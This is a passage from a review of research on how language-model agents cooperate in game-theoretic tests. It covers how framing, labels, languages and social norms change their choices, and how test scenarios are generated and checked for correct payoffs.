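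To test for causes, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos isolated one pattern of activity in Llama-3-8B and fixed its strength at one layer. As they raised the strength, the probability of Cooperate rose steadily from 0 to 0.925. The pattern can therefore control the choice, but it's uncertain what it represents. When they repeated their search on new prompts, they found a different pattern with a much weaker effect. In a stag hunt, strengthening the original pattern made the model more likely to choose the safe action, which doesn't rely on the partner, so it isn't a general pattern for cooperation. They intervened in only one small model, and the experiment doesn't show that the two words affect the choice through this pattern.

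Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's results also contradict their claim that the models' final probabilities of Cooperate have the same ranking as their cooperation after step-by-step reasoning. Llama-3-70B had the highest final probability of Cooperate but cooperated least after reasoning. The lens is applied before the model has written any reasoning, which may be why it doesn't predict the eventual choice.

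### One defector is enough

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also paired the four models with each other in the named game. Any two of the larger models cooperated in all 50 rounds. Every pair that included Llama-3-8B fell into mutual defection, and neither player cooperated in more than about three rounds.

The label can't fully explain the larger models' choices, because once their partner defected, they stopped choosing the option even though it was still labeled Cooperate. Stopping was sensible, since continuing would have earned them nothing. Their perfect scores against copies did not show that they reciprocate.

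Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe the collapse as contagion in mixed populations, but they tested only pairs. In a larger group, cooperators might keep cooperating with each other and defect only against the newcomer, if they can tell the players apart. The games also had only two actions, so a model could not use partial cooperation to test a partner it was unsure of.

### Newer models and stories with stakes

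Wording still matters for newer models. For *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write 1,535 high-stakes stories, 490 of them prisoner's dilemmas, and gave them to 15 models. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. On average, two copies of the same model both cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5.

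When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium action, defection, 91% of the time on average. When they kept the stories and added the payoffs as numbers, the share of choices that were best for the two players together fell by 10.6 percentage points across the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst result for both players. The share fell by 15 to 30 points for each of the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

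Adding the numbers nearly preserves the payoffs, because the stories already ranked the outcomes in words. Removing the story changes the situation much more, because autonomous weapons can kill people who are not players, and a payoff table for two ministers leaves those people out. An agent that limits the weapons in the story but defects in the bare table may be responding to a real difference in the stakes. In Dong and colleagues' terms, the part of the situation that matters to the person judging the agent has changed.

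Cobben and colleagues also tested a change with no such content. In a game where two copies of a model score by choosing the same option, they shuffled the order of the options, and the success rate fell by 10.5 points from 85%. Some of the earlier success had evidently come from both copies picking the first option, which works only if both see the options in the same order. The success rates of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by only 3 to 6 points.

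### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

People react to labels too. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), the psychologists Liberman, Samuels and Ross had American students and Israeli pilots play a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the Wall Street Game or the Community Game. In a comparison with 48 participants, cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game. Predictions based on the players' reputations did not distinguish cooperators from defectors.

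Later experiments mostly found smaller effects. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists a difference of 18.5 points in an experiment with 448 people by Ellingsen and colleagues, and 10.7 points in another with 204. Several other experiments found no significant difference, or one in the opposite direction. In the paper's own experiment, with 188 people in Zürich, the Community name raised contributions compared with the Wall Street name when a public goods game was repeated, but not when it was played only once.

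The shifts of 88 and 99 points in LLaMa-2 and GPT-4 are far larger than any of these, though the comparison is rough. The models read a whole story about friends or executives, while the human players usually played the same game under a different title.

Labels on the actions, which are closer to the Circle and Square test, have also had mixed effects on people. In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021), some participants chose between "I cooperate" and "I cheat", and others between "A" and "B". After each round, participants could pay to reduce their partner's earnings. The moral labels didn't affect cooperation in the first experiment, which had 98 participants. They increased it in the second, which had 93 participants and used computer programs as partners that fined anyone who cheated a cooperator.

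### When a label carries information

These effects could arise because a friendly name makes people care more about their partner, or because it makes them expect more cooperation. Ellingsen and colleagues separated the two explanations by letting one player move first. The second player then knew what the first had done, so the name could still change how much the second player cared, but not what they expected. The name no longer had an effect, which suggests that it works by changing expectations. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) also supports this explanation, although people surprisingly contributed more in the Wall Street Game than in the Community Game. That difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the players' beliefs.

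If labels affect behavior by changing what players expect of each other, a player can be right to respond to them, as in the stag hunt discussed earlier. In both of Mieth and colleagues' experiments, participants punished cheating more often when the button read "I cheat" than when it read "B". So a player is right to expect human partners to punish cheating more often under the moral label.

The argument can't explain GPT-4's jump to 98.7% cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that only maximizes its own points should defect whatever it expects its partner to do. The model may have given weight to a friend's payoff, which many users would want, or it may have continued the story the way such stories usually go.

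A label is also poor evidence of how a partner will act if the partner hasn't read it. Two copies of a model in a laboratory get the same prompt, so both see the same label. But if one company's software describes a deal to its agent as a partnership and the other company's describes it as a negotiation, the first agent may cooperate because of the word "partnership", which the other agent never saw.

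Models can use explicit information about other people even when the action names carry no meaning. In *Exploit or conform?*, Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026) tested three recent open models on one-shot games with actions named 1 and 2. In their snowdrift game, both players gain 3 dollars if at least one cooperates. Cooperating costs 1.50 dollars, split evenly if both cooperate. If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 1.5 + 0.75q on average and defecting earns 3q, so defecting earns more once q exceeds two thirds. The prompt told the models what percentage of the community thought action 1 was good. All three stopped cooperating at about 67%, as if that percentage were the chance that their partner would cooperate.

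Klingborg and colleagues write that sensitivity to social context "is not a flaw in itself", and they distinguish it from volatility, which is high when a small change in the community's beliefs causes a large change in behaviour. All three models were volatile in this test. But a player who maximised money would also switch abruptly at two thirds, so part of the volatility is correct play. The models' return to cooperation when the figure reached 100% is harder to defend, because against a player who is certain to cooperate, defecting earns 3 dollars and cooperating earns 2.25.

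Other rewordings give a partner no new information to act on. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models saw a score for how similar their partner was to them before playing a prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated less when the prompt gave the same score as "20% different" instead of "80% similar". In less clear cases, testers could borrow a design that Ellingsen and colleagues used with people and tell the agent that its partner has already cooperated. If the agent's choice still depends on the name of the game, uncertainty about the partner's move can't be the reason.

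## Changed norms, languages and cultures

A tester who changes only the story around a game can still use the payoffs to judge the agent's choice. Changes in norms are harder to test, because partners who follow a new norm may object to an action that the payoff table and the instructions both allow.

### Norms, conventions and payoff rules

Customers in a small bakery form a queue without a sign telling them to. Each expects the others to wait their turn and believes the others think people should wait. Somebody will complain if a customer pushes in. A belief about what others do is an empirical expectation, and a belief about what others approve of is a normative expectation. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) studies both kinds of expectation in groups of language model agents, and criticises earlier work for treating matching behaviour as proof of a norm.

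A convention such as driving on the left needs less support than queueing does, because it is in each driver's interest to keep to the same side as everyone else. A customer gains by pushing into a queue, so queueing depends on people who object. A parking meter is an example of a payoff rule. It charges the same fee whatever anyone thinks of the driver, and the driver can read the fee in advance.

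Norms and payoff rules can look alike in a formal model. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), older research on groups of software agents treats a sanction as a change to the offender's payoff, much like the 3-point fine for defecting described earlier. But a newcomer has to work out what a sanction was for, and *Reading the Room* (2026) points out that sanctions often don't reveal which rule the offender broke. For example, a new employee whose colleagues stop inviting her to lunch may never learn whether they minded her interrupting in meetings or heating fish in the microwave.

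If ten copies of a model each give half their tokens to a common pot, they may do so only because they are copies. A tester can check whether they are following a norm by asking the agents what they expect of each other, or by adding a player who gives nothing and seeing whether the rest respond.

### Ways to change a norm in a test

Testers can place the agent among partners who already follow a different rule, as in Melting Pot's visitor scenarios, and leave the rule unstated. *Reading the Room* argues that stating it would reduce the task to following instructions. In NormGym, Li and colleagues found that current agents learned unfamiliar norms only from their own violations, not from watching others break or keep a rule, and that training barely improved this. Such an agent has to break each rule at least once to learn it, which is tolerable for a rule about queuing but not for one about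 patients' records.

Another method is to keep the rule but change who may punish. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts special monitors, which watch the other agents and can fine or exclude them, with systems in which the agents sanction each other. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), the agents choose whom to punish and also write the rule, by proposing norms in ordinary language and voting for one. An agent that complied only because a monitor was watching may stop complying when the other agents take over enforcement, even though they expect the same behaviour as before.

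The easiest test is to describe another society's etiquette and ask the agent what is acceptable there. A tester can cover dozens of countries this way. But an agent can know that guests in some country should refuse a gift at first and still fail to recognise a polite refusal when it gets one.

### Groups with and without punishment

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose to join either a sanctioning group, whose members could punish and reward each other, or a group without sanctions. It then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally within the group. In the sanctioning group, a member could spend one token to add 1 token to another member's earnings or remove 3. Each agent earned 52 tokens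 a round if everyone contributed the full 20, and 40 if nobody contributed.

The agents saw what everybody had done in past rounds, but under new identifiers each time, so no agent could build a personal reputation. The prompts contained no goal. In the table, free-riding is the share of decisions in which the player contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The figures for people come from a 2006 experiment with a similar design.

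| Player | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% at the end | 93% at the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 |
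| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 |

The last five rows show OpenAI's early reasoning models, and the paper's title says that reasoning models become free-riders. That fits o1-mini and o1-preview but fits o3-mini less well, because o3-mini at medium effort always joined the sanctioning group and never free-rode. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, and all of these models are now old.

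People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. With o3-mini at high effort, contributions averaged 12.6 tokens, which should have earned each agent about 47.5 tokens a round. The agents averaged 36.95, less than they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

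Llama's contributions don't seem to depend on the threat of strong punishment. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues weakened punishment so that each token spent on it removed only one from the target, Llama still contributed 18.8 tokens on average. But its partners were copies of Llama that contributed too, so we can't tell from this experiment what Llama would do among people who free-ride and get away with it. The agents also chose their own groups, so a difference between the groups could come from the sanctions or from the kind of agent that joins.

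To check whether the wording mattered, the experimenters reframed the game as a community project. Contributions became "investments", and the two groups became the Independent Group and the Accountable Group. Llama's average contribution barely changed, from 18.7 to 18.8. The o1-mini model chose the sanctioning group about as often (28.0% of the time before and 28.6% after), but its free-riding fell from 69.3% to 45.7%.

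Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the story did not significantly change the core behaviour. They ran it only once per model, so the 24-point fall may be chance, but it would be a large effect if it replicated. The new prompt also told agents that their success depended on "how well your group collaborates", and "accountable" is a word of praise. The control therefore also hinted at what the community expects, and o1-mini may have responded to that hint rather than to the story.

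### Conventions that a population makes for itself

Partners can also change a norm among themselves. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with the naming game. In the main experiment, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw its last five meetings, and nobody told it that it belonged to a population.

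Every population settled on a single letter. Three of the four models did so by about the fifteenth round, and Llama-2-70b took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Which letter won depended partly on how agents reacted to failure. When the only options were Q and M, a Llama-3.1-70B agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, so a developer who tested the agent alone would have concluded that it was unbiased. But after playing M, then Q, and failing both times, the agent went back to M in 85% of cases. After playing Q, then M, and failing both times, it went back to Q in only 45%. By the third meeting, agents were choosing M 56% of the time, and later meetings amplified the difference.

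Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the losing letter. The share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% in a population of Llama-3-70B agents to 67% in one of Llama-2-70b agents. In a comparable experiment with people, about 25% was enough. Replacing a letter that the model favoured took a larger share. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B agents abandoned the less favoured letter even without the added agents.

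The populations at the two extremes differed in more than the model. The Llama-3 population had 48 agents that remembered three meetings, whereas the others had 24 agents that remembered five, and a shorter memory should make an old habit easier to displace. Still, 2% of 48 is a single agent. An agent that joins such a population may find that the convention it learned last week no longer holds, although nobody announced a change and the payoffs are the same. Each population also consisted of copies of one model, so these experiments don't show what happens when agents from several companies have to agree.

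### The same game in five languages

Researchers often use translation as a stand-in for cultural change. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had four models play ten-round games in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. A program translated the English prompts, and native speakers corrected the translations. Each agent had a cooperative or selfish personality and a neutral name, "agent1" or "agent2".

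To score inconsistency between languages, the researchers averaged the results within each language, separately for every combination of personalities and of whether the agents knew the number of rounds. Write ȳ(a, b, c) for that average, where a is the language, b the pair of personalities and c the knowledge of the game's length. The score is

C = (1/Z) · mean over b and c of [variance over a of ȳ(a, b, c)]

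Z is the largest value found, so the scores fall between 0 and 1 and rank the models against each other. The least consistent model gets 1 even if its behaviour hardly differs between languages.

Mistral Large was the least consistent model, and Llama 3.1 405B was among the most consistent. In the prisoner's dilemma, models tended to receive lower penalties in English, which means they cooperated more, especially GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a game where two players want to meet but prefer different places, all four models did best in French.

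Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, extended this to a public goods game in English and Vietnamese. Three copies of a model each decided whether to put 10 points into a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and split equally. The multiplier sets how tempting it is to keep the points:

| Multiplier | Cost to a player of contributing | Gain to each if all contribute |
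|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.3 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 2.9 | 0.3 | 19 |

In both languages, agents cooperated more when the multiplier was higher. Cooperation started at roughly 40% to 60% and declined over time, more steeply in Vietnamese. Agents with the selfish personality almost never contributed in either language. For those with the cooperative personality, cooperation rates differed by up to 29 percentage points between the languages. Language affected GPT-4o the most, while Mistral Large cooperated at nearly the same rate in both.

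The paper's conclusion that English brought out much more cooperation "across all models" therefore doesn't fit its result for Mistral. Mistral's steadiness is also surprising because the same model family was the least consistent in FAIRGAME. The two studies used different games and different sets of languages, so sensitivity to language may depend on the task as much as on the model.

Huynh and colleagues also sorted the models' play in the prisoner's dilemma into standard strategies, such as always defecting, but the paper contradicts itself about the results. The main text reports that constant defection was most common in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese. The appendix reports that it was most common in English, and that Vietnamese had the most unconditional cooperation. Both passages suggest that the models absorbed cultural values from their training text. The appendix attributes the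 English result to individualism and the Vietnamese one to collectivism. If culture can explain either set of results, neither gives much support to the cultural explanation.

### Why a translated prompt is not another culture

A flaw in two of FAIRGAME's prompts is a simpler explanation for some of the differences. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, which reuses the prompts, reports that all five language versions describe the outcomes as penalties, but the Arabic and Chinese versions tell the agent to maximise its reward.

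The flaw could reverse an agent's choice. If the partner defects, a player gets a penalty of 6 for defecting and 10 for cooperating. If the partner cooperates, the penalties are 0 and 2. An agent that minimises its penalty should therefore defect, while an agent that takes "maximise" literally and aims for the bigger number should cooperate. Its cooperation would then look like the effect of a more cooperative culture, when it actually came from misreading one sentence.

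The paper that identified the flaw treats the five prompts as five different stimuli and does not infer a cultural mechanism. The language with the most cooperation also differed among the newer models it tested, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model playing in a given language follows the norms of that language's speakers.

Even a perfect translation of the prompt does not change who the agent plays with. In these experiments, an agent prompted in Vietnamese plays with copies of itself, none of which grew up in Vietnam or will meet the others again in everyday life. Human societies differ in how people treat each other. In 2001, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported results from 15 small-scale societies playing the ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing if one refuses the other's offer. Average offers from students in industrial countries are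 usually 43% to 48% of the total. In the small-scale societies, they ranged from 26% to 58%.

Refusals differed too. The Machiguenga of Peru made the lowest offers and almost never refused one. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. An agent that offers 45% everywhere would give away more than it needs to among the Machiguenga, while among the Au and Gnau, raising its offer might not make acceptance more likely. It could learn either pattern from partners who behave like the local people, whatever language they use.

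Another problem with repeating Henrich's experiment with language models is that a model told it is Machiguenga might reproduce the published averages without being able to cope with a Machiguenga partner. When Flint Ashery and colleagues informally asked models about the ultimatum game in early 2024, most replied that they had based their choices on the published literature.

### Judging manners in 75 countries

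A more direct approach is to test the agent on what people in a particular place find acceptable. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,633 short situations based on the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference work that draws on interviews with communities. In one, Michael finishes all his food at a friend's dinner party to show that he enjoyed it. In Egypt this is a mistake, because a guest should leave a little food as a sign of abundance. The model has to say whether the behaviour is acceptable by answering yes, no or neutral, where neutral means that the behaviour neither follows nor breaks the norm.

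The situations contain no place names. The tester adds context at one of three levels: the country alone, the country and a general value such as appreciation for the host's effort, or the specific rule. The table gives the accuracy of the best models.

| Context given | Best models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 51–56% | not tested |
| Country and value | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| Specific rule | 82–88% | 95.6% |

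The human figure for country and value is based on only 36 situations, which people from India, China and South Korea judged for their own countries. GPT-4 has the highest score in the last row, but a version of GPT-4 wrote the situations. Several of the better models scored higher on English-speaking countries than on African and Islamic ones.

The task is mostly reading comprehension when the prompt gives the specific rule and mostly recall when it gives only the country. Scores were about 30 points lower with only the country, which suggests that these models often lacked the local knowledge or didn't retrieve it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may know much more. Rao and colleagues also cite several studies in which asking in a culture's own language worked no better than asking in English, which is another reason not to treat translation as a cultural test.

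In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models discuss the same situations before answering. Debate raised accuracy and made it more even across groups of countries. With debate, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters came close to the accuracy of one with 27 billion. The debating models had no new information about Egypt, so part of the weakness must come from how a single model uses the information it already has.

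### Learning manners by meeting people

*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) turns this kind of material into conversations. Its 1,264 scenarios are set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. The agent has a goal, such as getting a favour, and talks for up to four turns with a partner from that culture. The partner doesn't explain the local norm and withholds the favour unless the agent follows it. Afterwards, a judge gives the agent a reputation score of −1, 0 or 1. The agent therefore learns that something went wrong but not which rule it broke, as in the situation *Reading the Room* describes.

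The researchers compared different kinds of memory in small models, with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. In one version, the agent updated its notes on the partner's beliefs and wishes at every turn. In another, it reviewed each finished conversation and its score, then wrote down the norms it had inferred. Memory generally helped, in English and across the five languages. Notes written after the conversation supported longer-term learning better than notes updated at every turn, and they also helped in scenarios that were new to the agent.

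The transfer to new scenarios is the more important result. In the repeated meetings, the agent played the same scenarios three times, and one of the two sets of notes it received always came from the scenario it was about to replay, so its improvement there may not reflect a more general skill. The method also has a weakness, since the same model, Gemma 4 31B, both played the partner and judged the agent. An agent that learned Gemma's version of Japanese manners would score well whether or not people in Japan agreed with it.

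### When following the norm is the mistake

Both tests reward an agent for following local norms, and there is a good case for this. Rao and colleagues argue that a system that keeps to one culture's habits serves other users worse and may alienate them. The case is nearly conclusive for pure conventions, because an agent that keeps using its own letter in the naming game gains nothing and makes its partner lose points.

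One argument against adapting agents to "the local norm" is that the norm is often a simplification. The Cultural Atlas records the dominant customs of each country, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge that customs also vary by region, class and group. They add that people may see an agent's close imitation of their group as manipulative, and that a very adaptable system could reinforce hostile views between groups with a history of conflict. They would rather let users state their own values or opt out of some adaptation. This protects users from stereotyping, but it doesn't protect other people from harm caused by a user's values.

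A rough calculation shows where the two views differ. Let p be the probability that the norm is in force and applies to the agent, s the harm that ignoring it would then do to others, and h the harm that following it would do. Following the norm is better when p × s is greater than h. Leaving a little food on a plate does almost no harm, so even weak evidence of the custom is enough to justify following it. In the earlier example of shops that keep prices high together, h is large because high prices harm customers. Punishment for ignoring the norm doesn't count towards s, because otherwise a community could justify any demand by punishing refusal harshly enough.

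The tests mostly leave out h. Liu, Reichart and Korhonen had people check 100 of their scenarios, and the checkers judged that 10% involved stereotyping, mainly in the roles given to Japanese women. An agent can earn full marks in such a scenario by playing along with the stereotype, so its score doesn't show whether it would ever decline to.

NormAd's neutral situations come closest to testing whether models hold back from applying a norm, because the correct answer is that the norm is irrelevant to what happened. In one, set in Mexico, Alex shares his lunch with a friend who arrives unexpectedly, and the rule supplied is that guests may compliment the food whether or not they like it. Even when given the rule, five of the best models averaged only 42% on such cases, while people scored 98%.

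## Generating new scenarios automatically

Software can produce thousands of scenarios that no developer has seen, at little cost. For example, a version of GPT-4 wrote the situations in NormAd, and GPT-5.1 wrote the stories in GT-HarmBench. It is harder to know what each scenario tests, because a model asked for a prisoner's dilemma may write something else. The table compares three methods.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What testers check | What goes wrong |
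|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining fixed parameters | Allowed values for each rule | Every combination, with exact payoffs | Duplicates | Games share one form, and some are pointless |
| Having a model write from a scheme | Categories, examples or a form to fill in | Stories with characters and goals | Logic, safety and realism | The story loses its intended structure |
| Changing a game to bring out a behaviour | A description of the behaviour and a stock of games | Playable games with programmed partners | Trial runs and matched controls | The change has no effect, or changes too much at once |

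### Combining fixed parameters

Manning and Horton made their population of 883,320 games by varying one game. In the original, two players each request an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who requests exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. They turned six features of this game into parameters: the lowest number allowed, the highest, the size of the bonus, the rule for the guaranteed points, the rule for the bonus, and a "gap" that some of the bonus rules use. They then took every combination of values and removed duplicates, which arise because seven of the eleven bonus rules ignore the gap.

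Changing one value can change the kind of game. Suppose players pick a number from 5 to 14, receive that many points, and get a bonus of 10 if both pick 5. Two players who pick 5 earn 15 each, while a player who picks 14 is guaranteed 14, so this is a stag hunt. If the bonus is 8 instead, two players who pick 5 earn only 13 each, so picking 14 is better whatever the other player does.

The payoffs are exact because the rules define them and no model has to put them into a story. But combining values mechanically produces some pointless games. Under one rule, players get the bonus if their numbers add up to the highest number allowed. If the range is 15 to 20, the smallest possible sum is 30, so nobody can win the bonus.

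Manning and Horton tested how well AI agents could predict people's choices in such games. They wrote prompts for GPT-4o that described different depths of strategic reasoning, then chose the mixture that best fit a sample of fewer than 200 human choices in the original game. Months later, they drew 1,500 games at random from the new population and recruited 4,500 people online, about three per game. After exclusions, 4,249 players and 1,490 games remained.

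On average across the human choices, the agents gave the actual choice 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the special prompts, 1.48 times as much as a standard model of limited human reasoning, and 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium. The ratio was only 1.22 against a uniform guess, which treats every allowed number as equally likely, so the uniform guess predicted people's choices better than the other three rivals did.

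### Why 1,490 games can stand for the rest

Let Λ be the agents' advantage over a rival in one game, measured as the average difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. With n randomly drawn games, the sample average of Λ has a standard error of

SD(Λ) / √n

where SD is the standard deviation across the sampled games. An average of 0.43 corresponds to the ratio of 1.54, since e^0.43 is 1.54.

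The games were chosen at random, like the respondents in an opinion poll, so the sample could favour the agents only by luck, and the standard error measures how large the resulting error is likely to be. Precision depends mainly on the number of games. Three players give a noisy value of Λ for any one game, but the noise averages out over 1,490 games.

Fixing the population in advance prevents researchers from dropping a bonus rule after seeing the agents do badly on it. Dropping the rule would improve the average only by making the population easier. Manning and Horton settled the population, the agents and most of the analysis before anybody played, but they added the comparison with the model of limited reasoning later.

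The sample gives no statistical guarantee about games that had no chance of being drawn, such as a game with a twelfth bonus rule, a repeated game or a negotiation. The agents predicted better than the equilibrium in about 62% of the sampled games, so the average result doesn't hold for every game.

The claim also depends on how likely each game was to be drawn. Games that use the gap make up roughly 70% of the population but made up only about 40% of the draws, because of a mistake in handling duplicates. The averaged results therefore underweight these games. The agents did not do significantly worse than any rival under any bonus rule, so the correct weights would probably not reverse the conclusion.

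None of this measures cooperation, because in a game where people undercut each other, an agent predicts well by undercutting too. A study of cooperation could use the same sampling design, with each game's cooperation rate in place of Λ, but it would need a population of games with enough social dilemmas. Only six of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's 48 random games were social dilemmas.

### Having a model write the story

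Stories can cover strikes, loans and friendships, which number-picking games leave out. Chan and colleagues (2023) tried to get such stories while keeping control of the payoffs. Writers filled in a form with separate fields for the situation, the two actions and the reasons the payoffs made it a prisoner's dilemma.

People found it hard to write prisoner's dilemmas. Chan and colleagues rejected 34 of the 80 that paid workers wrote, many of which were really games of chicken or stag hunts. An OpenAI model of the time, text-davinci-002, wrote another 400, and paid checkers accepted 136 of them, or 34%. Even that figure is too high, because when Chan and colleagues rechecked 20 of the dilemmas themselves, they disagreed with the checkers' majority verdict on 85%. The model's explanations of why the parties would or wouldn't meet again were so poor that the researchers discarded them and wrote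 their own.

SOTOPIA, a test environment also from 2023, uses ratings from GPT-4 instead of a payoff table. Goel and Zhu's *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (2025) describes each task as a setting, two character profiles and a private goal for each character. Two language models play the characters, and GPT-4 rates them on seven scales, including whether they reached their goals, kept their secrets and preserved the relationship. To get more scenarios, Goel and Zhu showed GPT-4 existing ones for a given type of relationship, such as friends or strangers, and asked for new ones. They checked the results by hand for quality and repetition, and ended up with 41 for each type.

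Some of these scenarios still differ only in the charity one character is collecting for. This is useful here because the characters remember earlier meetings, and someone who has just donated may refuse to donate again. In a test without memory, these scenarios would be nearly identical.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Arena*, wanted broader coverage, so they started from a scheme with six dimensions:

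- whether a human user takes part (2 options)
- whether the scene involves two people or a group (2)
- the relationship, such as family, boss and employee, or strangers (5)
- whether the interests are zero-sum, negative-sum or positive-sum (3)
- the need at stake, from food to self-fulfilment (5)
- whether the occasion is formal (2)

The options combine into 2 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 600 templates. For each scenario, a program picks one option per dimension at random, and a Qwen3 model writes a plot, a scene and an opening dialogue. When given only the categories, the model kept writing the most typical example of each, so Wang and colleagues also gave it ten keywords from a randomly chosen chapter of an old book as loose inspiration. In one scenario, Alex, whose start-up has just raised money, has coffee with Jamie, a former colleague whose department is being reorganised.

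The same Qwen3 model then screens the drafts against a list of rules, and people review those that remain. This left 5,702 scenarios. One rule excludes lopsided conflicts, such as one between a child's safety on a balcony and somebody's taste for an open railing. Other rules exclude crime, financial misconduct and serious betrayal. Those exclusions are reasonable for a test of social skill, but they remove many of the cases needed to test whether an agent will exploit a trusting partner.

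The published rules don't require anyone to check that the finished story keeps the interests assigned to its characters. For example, a template may call for a zero-sum conflict, but the model may write one in which both characters could gain by talking. Scoring was also harder to automate than writing. When four language models were used to judge which of two replies was better, they matched the experts' labels in 43% to 45% of cases, while human annotators matched them in 84%.

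YS, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOTOPIA-TOM*, did build a check on the internal logic of each scenario. Their scenarios are set in workplaces, where three to five agents each know different facts and have instructions about which ones to share. In one, a personnel officer has to plan layoffs with a manager and a finance officer without revealing that a certain employee is on protected leave. The scenarios came about in four steps:

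1. People wrote two good examples and one faulty example for each of eight industries, with an explanation of the fault.
2. GPT-5.2, with little reasoning, wrote new scenarios from these examples.
3. GPT-5.2, with more reasoning, checked each scenario and corrected it with as few changes as possible. For every fact that an agent was supposed to learn, some other agent had to know it and be allowed to share it.
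4. Four people each reviewed 40 of the resulting 160 scenarios.

The reviewers found four errors, two of which were goals that no agent could reach. This is a far better result than Chan and colleagues had, probably in part because the models are newer. The condition is also easier to check, because determining whether another agent holds a fact and may share it is close to a list lookup. YS and colleagues also released 600 scenarios without human review. At the same error rate, about 15 would be faulty, but the true number could be higher because only one person read each reviewed scenario.

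### When one added detail changes the game

A story can be logical, safe and realistic and still have the wrong payoffs. Suppose we ask a model for a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and it writes about two farms that share a pond during a drought. Cooperating means pumping only by day, defecting means pumping day and night, and the payoffs are income in thousands of dollars. To make the story more realistic, the model adds that the county pays $3,000 to any farm that pumps only by day. The table shows one farm's income, in thousands of dollars.

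| The farm's choice | Neighbour pumps only by day | Neighbour pumps day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Only by day, no grant | 3 | 0 |
| Only by day, with the grant | 6 | 3 |
| Day and night | 5 | 1 |

With the grant, pumping only by day earns more whatever the neighbour does (6 instead of 5, or 3 instead of 1), so a farmer who cares only about money would now "cooperate". An agent that does so every time would get a perfect cooperation score, but the score wouldn't show how it behaves when cooperating earns it less.

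A payoff check catches this. A reader who doesn't know which game the writer intended works out the four payoffs from the finished story, and a program tests whether T > R > P > S for each player. Here T is 5, R is 6, P is 1 and S is 3, so T > R and P > S both fail. If the story has no numbers, the reader can use the three conditions that Chan and colleagues state in words. The first condition holds because both farms prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The second fails because it requires each farm to prefer defecting whatever the other does. A reader who checked only the first condition would wrongly accept the story.

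A smaller change, such as a grant of $1,500, can also turn the story into a different game. R is then 4.5 and S is 1.5, so defecting is still better against a neighbour who cooperates, but cooperating is better against one who defects, which makes it a game of chicken. A numerical diversity score would not detect these changes, because the stories are equally varied with and without the grant.

The check has to come after the last edit, because someone making the story more realistic can add a grant as easily as the first writer can. It should also cover whether the farmers expect to deal with each other again, which the four payoffs don't include. The reader is the weak point of the check, since it requires the same judgment that the paid checkers in 2023 found hardest, which was whether an explanation of the parties' incentives made sense.

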